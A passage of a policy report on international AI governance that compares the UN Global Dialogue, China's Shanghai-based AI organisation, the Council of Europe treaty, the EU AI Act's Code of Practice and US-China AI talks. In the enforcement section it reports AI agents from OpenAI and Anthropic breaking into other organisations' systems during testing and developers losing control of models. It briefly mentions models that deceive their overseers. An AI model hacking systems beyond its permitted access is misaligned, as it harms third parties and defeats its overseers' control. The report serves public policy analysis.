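López and Tammsaar published a Co-Chairs' Summary in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

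1. AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
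4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

This list does not include testing of frontier models or disclosure by their developers, although most non-government groups had ranked safety first and Guterres had made transparency a priority. The co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Dialogue has so far reached only the first of the five levels of result, holding a meeting, because the summary is the co-chairs' own account and not a text that governments negotiated.

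One practical product was an expanded version of the UN AI Resource Hub, a website that lists the UN's own AI projects. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, records that officials had found 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and that only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. Most of the 623 were tools or research reports, and far fewer were training courses. The hub should make it easier for a small ministry to find help, but it does not disclose what AI developers know about their models.

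At a private discussion in July that Tanner and colleagues summarised, several participants took a hopeful view of the meeting, and more than one called it the first genuine chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others thought the talks at the meeting had been abstract and the path ahead was unclear.

### The American objection

On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A State Department spokesperson told NBC News that the United States supports "like-minded nations working together" on AI. It favours approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NBC News' *U.S.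 rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

Trump had sounded friendlier to the UN that same week. He told the General Assembly about a plan to use AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". His government may therefore accept a UN role in a specific project that the United States has designed, even though it rejects a general UN role in governing AI.

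The Dialogue cannot give orders to anyone, so the charge of "centralized control" makes more sense as a worry about where such talks may lead. Voluntary principles can later enter national laws, as the OECD's definition of AI did, and American companies would have to follow those laws abroad. The concern about authoritarian influence fits the Dialogue better, since China and Russia have the same right to speak there as any democracy. That concern would also explain why the United States has stayed in the Network, to which China does not belong. American officials used the same phrase about countering authoritarian influence to justify their work in the Network.

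The weakness of this strategy is that a forum continues even when a country limits its involvement. China can use the Dialogue to seek support from developing countries while the United States sends an adviser. The EU shares some of the American concern about authoritarian governments, but it has chosen to take part and argue for independent science and human rights.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people, while South Korea has its own AI developers, belongs to the Network and has hosted an AI summit.

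The co-chairs have a harder task than López and Tammsaar had. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments will use the result in September 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to creating both the panel and the Dialogue. In November 2026 the co-chairs were still planning the preparations for the New York meeting, including the themes, the form of the consultations and what these should produce.

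In principle, evidence would pass from the UN Panel to governments roughly as follows:

1. The panel publishes its annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects.
2. The co-chairs use them to choose themes and prepare questions for governments.
3. Governments discuss the evidence and try to agree on which problems need international action.
4. The agreed priorities go to the September review.

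One possible test is how governments respond to the September 2026 brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, which warns about failures that cross borders. Governments could make sharing information about serious incidents a priority, but to create an incident channel they would still have to decide later what to report, to whom and how quickly.

The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, so governments may have to do most of their preparatory work with the 2026 report and the briefs. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, recommends that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations from the start, rather than waiting for the next report. This would help, although a good report cannot settle a disagreement about whether the UN should have a role at all.

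The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The panel has a three-year term, but participants in the July discussion noted that the Dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session. If governments fail to agree on even a short list of priorities in 2027, they will have less reason to extend that mandate.

### From China's proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference issued China's Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a source of unprecedented opportunities and risks and a potential "international public good".

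The Action Plan has 13 points, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI through infrastructure, open-source software, shared data, common standards and help for developing countries. One point, on safety, calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, the sharing of information about threats, and research to make AI more transparent and easier to interpret. The plan also supports the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. It is voluntary, sets no deadlines and does not require Chinese companies to publish their test results.

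The Action Plan came out three days after the Trump administration's AI plan, which included a policy of countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Li's proposal therefore gave other governments a clear contrast to the US plan, whether or not he timed it for that purpose.

President Xi Jinping promoted the new organisation to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Chinese officials announced faster preparations at a June 2026 press conference on China's ideas for global governance. Before the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July, no other country had formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and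 Guterres attended.

The 29 original signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 other Asian countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

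### What the members have agreed to

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more practical functions: aligning technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

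The ministry's summary of the agreement does not describe the governing organs, how members vote, who pays or how many ratifications the treaty needs. These rules usually decide who controls an international organisation. With one vote per member, for example, African governments could outvote China on which training programmes to fund, but they would have much less influence under the same voting rule if China paid nearly all the costs and chose the director.

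A government that has signed the treaty normally still has to ratify it under its own law. China was the first to do so, in November 2026, through the Standing Committee of its legislature, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that Xi announced in July that the organisation had come into being, but that in November a Chinese spokesman was still describing plans to get it running. For now, the organisation is best understood as a signed agreement, level two on the scale, that has not yet produced any joint work.

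### Who stayed out

The United States, Canada, Britain and the EU's member states did not sign in July. India, Japan and South Korea are not among the signatories that China's foreign ministry named, although it did not name all of the first 29. Apart from China, none of the named members has a leading frontier developer.

None of the absent Western governments seems to have given a detailed public reason. American membership is almost unthinkable, since a Shanghai body proposed by China is clearly the kind of thing the State Department wants to counter. For the EU, the likely obstacles are human rights and independent science, which were central to its statement in Geneva but do not appear in China's summary of the treaty. European governments can also talk to China and to developing countries at the Dialogue without helping to build a Chinese-led organisation.

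The two forums differ most in their legal form:

| | Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all 193 UN members; 163 countries attended in 2026 | 38 founding members by November 2026; others may join |
| Legal form | A meeting under a General Assembly resolution | An intergovernmental organisation under a treaty |
| Base | None; Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Shanghai |
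| Budget | No membership fees; several UN bodies share the secretariat's work | Not stated in China's summary |
| Duty to disclose | None | None among its published aims and functions |

A treaty organisation can hire staff and keep working between meetings, which the Dialogue's co-chairs cannot easily do. But neither forum requires governments to report incidents or developers to publish their tests. This gap is particularly important for the Shanghai organisation, because many members are likely to use Chinese models, and few Chinese developers publish the results of their risk evaluations. A country could join the organisation, adopt a Chinese model on favourable terms and still learn nothing new about the model's dangers.

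### A rival system or a service to poorer countries

Tanner and colleagues wrote that China has ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. On this view, the Shanghai organisation will split the world into countries that follow rules made in China and countries that follow the United States and its allies. The list of founders gives the argument some support, since it includes Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela but very few rich democracies.

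China describes the organisation as a service. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented it as a response to the global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide". According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the foreign ministry wants to spread the benefits of AI and ensure its use for good. The governments' ranking before the Dialogue confirms that the need is real. China can help meet it, because its companies release many of the best models whose weights anyone can download.

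These two accounts can both be true. A training programme in Laos might help local engineers and also win customers for Chinese companies. Rich countries' aid often works the same way. The United States is also building its own groups. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths among partner countries. By the end of June 2026, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, and 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement on AI and growth.

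Some governments are avoiding a choice between the two. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. France involved Brazil, another founder of the Shanghai organisation, in the G7 summit in Evian. Guterres's presence at the signing makes it harder to portray the organisation as a direct challenge to the UN, though it does not mean that he approves of everything the organisation does later.

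A lasting split is more likely to start with technical standards than with speeches. If the Shanghai organisation adopted a safety test for medical AI that Chinese products already pass, while European hospitals required a different one, a developer in Jakarta would have to build for one market or pay to pass both tests, and regulators could no longer compare the results. If the organisation instead used tests that the Network's members also accept, it could bring Chinese developers into a common system of measurement.

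## Binding transparency rules from Europe

Two European institutions have tried to create legal duties to disclose information about AI, which neither the UN's Global Dialogue nor the Shanghai organisation imposes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drafted a treaty on AI that is also open to countries outside Europe but is not yet in force. The European Union, a separate body with 27 members, has passed the AI Act, which applies to every company that sells AI there. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that ignore them.

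### The Council of Europe's treaty

The treaty, usually called the Framework Convention on AI, is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 8, each party must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" for AI systems, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Other articles require each party to ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that the authorities can see the documents, and that people affected by a decision learn enough to challenge it.

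The treaty is mainly about the rights of individuals. If a tax office used AI to choose which households to audit, for example, a family on the list should be able to find out that AI played a part and contest the result. The family would not learn whether the underlying model could also help somebody attack a power grid. Each government has wide freedom to decide what is "adequate", and parties would report to a regular conference that could not fine them.

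The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the obligations directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A party can exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence. Most research on systems that are not yet in use is also exempt.

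By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories: the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay, and 15 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. China has not signed. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 countries as signatories, presumably because the EU signed on behalf of France, Germany and Italy.

Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, followed by a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so three member states and one more signatory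 still have to ratify. If all four ratified on 10 January 2027, the treaty would come into force on 1 May.

The Biden administration signed the treaty on the first day. The Trump administration has not ratified it, and the Dutch database still lists the American signature. A state that has only signed a treaty has very few obligations. It should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but even this duty ends once it makes clear that it will not join. The United States therefore has no transparency duties under the treaty, and neither does any other country yet.

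### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that companies build with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

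Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk". This means that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so that its failure or misuse could harm health, safety or rights across the EU. A developer can estimate the training total by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens of training text, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

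6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer of this model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than the total suggests, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities match those of the leading models.

Computing power is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger, and a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or also consider models' abilities, since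 a small office cannot examine hundreds of models closely.

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the paperwork, but only if the model has no systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers Europeans an open model with systemic risk therefore has the same duties as OpenAI.

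According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must protect these models from theft and report serious incidents.

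### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties only briefly and does not define, for example, what counts as a proper test. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while those that do not are still bound by the same duties and must convince the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

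The Code has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for recording the information the Act requires, and the copyright chapter gives practical ways to comply with EU copyright law. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

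This last chapter resembles the voluntary safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, but it is far more detailed. The text from the European Commission (2025) requires a signatory to:

1. identify the model's systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could cause harm
2. run state-of-the-art tests and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
3. set measurable risk tiers, based mainly on the model's abilities, including at least one that the model has not reached
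4. add a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail
5. go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards, limit the release or withdraw the model

The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments. But it has to justify the decision to a regulator that can demand evidence, and it cannot drop the duty to assess risks by editing its own policy.

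The chapter also gives outside evaluators some access and protection. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can avoid this requirement if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and their disclosure procedures can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections are stronger than some of the terms that evaluators accepted at OpenAI in November 2026, but they apply to models on the market and not to everything inside the company.

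When signatories identify risks, they must consider relevant information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes if the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has endorsed it for that purpose. The Network's voluntary research could therefore become part of how companies comply with the law, if the AI Office chooses to use it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories:

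| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025. The list of signatories has since become shorter, but it still includes the large American companies. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it.

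### What a developer tells whom

A hypothetical American company has signed the whole Code and is training the model described above, which uses 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It wants to start selling the model in Europe on 1 June. On 1 March its engineers realise that training will pass the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on 15 March, it must confirm its safety framework by 12 April. Before 1 June it must also send the AI Office a Model Report explaining its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

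| Who receives it | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used for training. A short version of the framework and Model Report, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| Firms that build on the model | What the model can and cannot do, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data |
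| The AI Office | The notification, the full framework and the Model Report. On request, technical documentation on the model's design, training, test results, computing power and energy use |

Suppose the company's tests show that the model helped novices complete three of 12 difficult steps in making a toxin, and that a filter reduced this to one. The AI Office would read about the tests in the Model Report, along with the company's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A firm in Lisbon that builds hospital software on the model would learn the model's limits and permitted uses, but probably not the toxin results. The public might get a summary, though companies need to publish one only in some circumstances, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

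Most of the new transparency thus consists of confidential reports to one regulator, the AI Office. Outside scientists cannot check the tests, so the public depends on the office to understand the reports and act on them.

In September a cyberattack that used the model shuts down a regional power network. Under the Act, the company must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

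- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power network
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the two-day deadline, so a company cannot wait until it has finished investigating. It must update its report as it learns more, but reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to EU rules on data breaches, under which a company that reports a leak does not automatically face a penalty. Without this protection, lawyers would have a strong reason to advise companies not to report.

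### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not penalise companies for ignoring the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Two incidents had just shown why this power might be necessary. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Commission officials said the same day that they were talking to both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

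Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same article reports that the AI Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

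The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers in Europe, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision until then had been "very cooperative". Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

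The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office's independent scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

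On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The companies' answers are not public, but binding rules let officials demand a better answer when the first is inadequate, which none of the voluntary schemes allows.

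### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

The investigation may fail because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market. Constantin reported that lawyers think this exemption puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, an agent that breaks out of a laboratory and attacks another company could be exempt from the Act until its developer starts selling it.

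The Commission has a reasonable opposing case. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use, and signatories of the Code have promised to do this throughout a model's life. The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale, so it protects developers most when they test a model they have never released, and much less when Europeans can already use the model. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

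Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but a company that believes the Act does not cover its internal tests may think it has nothing to report. Benifei's complaint about the blog post suggests that the EU had no working channel for such cases in July.

The AI Office may also be short of staff. It has more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring so that the EU could compete with Britain's institute for specialists. Reading a Model Report critically takes much the same skill as writing one, and the companies pay far more for it.

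The Commission has so far announced no fines or recalls under these rules. Four months is too short to expect any, especially since the regulation governing evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the AI Office's first choices would determine whether companies take the Code seriously. The formal requests to two leading developers are a serious start.

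### What the simplification law delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement of the general-purpose rules began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the higher-than-expected burden of compliance to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments.

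The main delay affects "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rules for uses such as hiring and education will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI.

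Other amendments made the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office gained new enforcement powers, including penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

The law firm Steptoe (2026) points out that the amendments do not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. Newspaper summaries about Europe "delaying the AI Act" are therefore misleading about frontier AI. Under an older transition period that still applies, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

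### Objections from Washington and from companies

The American government complains that Europe is regulating an industry the United States leads. JD Vance made this complaint in his Paris speech, and in April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. The Commission usually replies that its rules apply equally to everyone who sells in the EU, including European companies such as Mistral AI.

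European companies have objected too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Regnier said there would be no pause. The Commission later proposed a delay for high-risk systems but kept the timetable for general-purpose models.

PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission responds that signing reduces companies' paperwork and gives them more certainty, and that companies that refuse must still obey the law.

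Meta had a point about both problems. The dispute over internal tests shows that even specialists cannot agree on what the Act covers, and the Act itself does not require a company to give outside evaluators free access to a version of its model with few safeguards. The Commission can fairly respond that the Code is optional, but a company that rejects it must prove that its own approach is as good. Meta is therefore still supervised despite its refusal, and may well have to answer more questions than its rivals.

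### Disclosure outside Europe

Many people expected European law to change what developers disclose elsewhere, because a company that has written a safety document for EU regulators can easily publish it worldwide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested the Code's safety chapter might shape global expectations. METR (2025) has since marked which parts of a safety framework come from the Code, including sections on risk tiers and how a company records changes.

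Google DeepMind's safety framework changed after Google signed the Code in summer 2025. The February 2025 version had thresholds for misuse in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, and it discussed models that deceive their overseers. It had no threshold for harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in a new version published in September 2025.

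The timing and the unusual subject suggest that the Code had some influence. There was no industry-wide move in this direction, as OpenAI had removed persuasion from the main risks in its own framework in April. But Google DeepMind presented the change as a result of its research on manipulation, and might have made it without the Code. The new threshold is also a statement of the company's plans and does not by itself reveal any test results. The Code therefore probably had a modest effect, making one public document more complete.

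American state laws make Europe's influence harder to isolate. If an American company now publishes more about its tests, California's law on safety frameworks is at least as likely a cause as the EU's rules. The California law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The public therefore gets more information under California's rules than under the EU's, though the AI Office receives more in confidence. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

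Governments outside the EU gain little from the reports that the AI Office receives, because EU law keeps those reports confidential. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to use this knowledge in international forums and to work closely with other governments, while respecting trade secrets. Even a general warning that several developers had reported the same kind of failure would be useful to a regulator in Nairobi or Tokyo.

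China also has binding rules, though they mainly cover content. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese law does not require developers to publish tests for dangerous abilities, so Chinese officials may know things about the country's models that foreign governments cannot find out.

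## Talks between the United States and China

Most frontier developers work in the United States or China, so the next dangerous model failure will probably start in one of those two countries. No multilateral rule obliges either government to warn the other about it, and the EU's AI Act binds companies, not foreign governments. A bilateral agreement could establish the duty to warn that larger bodies have not.

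### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and no second round followed. The delegations issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

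According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the meeting as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks. The delegations reflected these aims, since the United States sent technical experts and China political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. American officials had also ruled out negotiating over technology controls, the subject China cared about most.

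Relations then worsened, and in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden left office the following January. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called it remarkable, given the pace of the technology, that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

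During that gap, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on one sentence, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. Six months earlier, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to make it, as the United States, Britain and France already had. China had therefore moved to a position the Americans had requested, which is more than the Geneva delegations achieved.

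The Lima statement is still only a text, the second of the five levels of result. Neither country is known to have planned to let software launch a missile, so the leaders may have promised only what they were already doing. The statement also covers only the final decision, not the steps before it. If an AI system misread satellite images and reported 20 incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but would base it on the system's mistake. The leaders did not agree on a way to verify the promise, and verification would be very difficult because no nuclear power is likely to show a rival how its command system works.

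### The return to official talks

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks under the Trump administration. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and that they expected tighter controls on China's AI development to follow.

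The first session took place on 20 September at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan, which lent the room but took no part. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Nikkei reported earlier that the Americans also planned to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

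Greer said export controls on AI chips were not part of the discussion. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had included AI, but Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal.

Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the session as the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Attaching AI to the trade talks gives it access to senior officials and an existing timetable, but also exposes it to trade disputes. If the tariff truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would also be arguing about soybeans and rare earths.

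### The agreement of September 2026

At the end of Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced that they had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

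The two governments published almost identical sentences about AI but used different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, published a day later, refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", and Chinese officials still say "AI". Either China agreed to the American term and then ignored it, or the White House overstated what the leaders had agreed.

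If "super intelligence" means AI in general, as it does for Trump, the two texts cover the same systems. But in the narrower sense that most researchers use, hardly any incident today would qualify, and an official could use that as an excuse not to make an embarrassing call.

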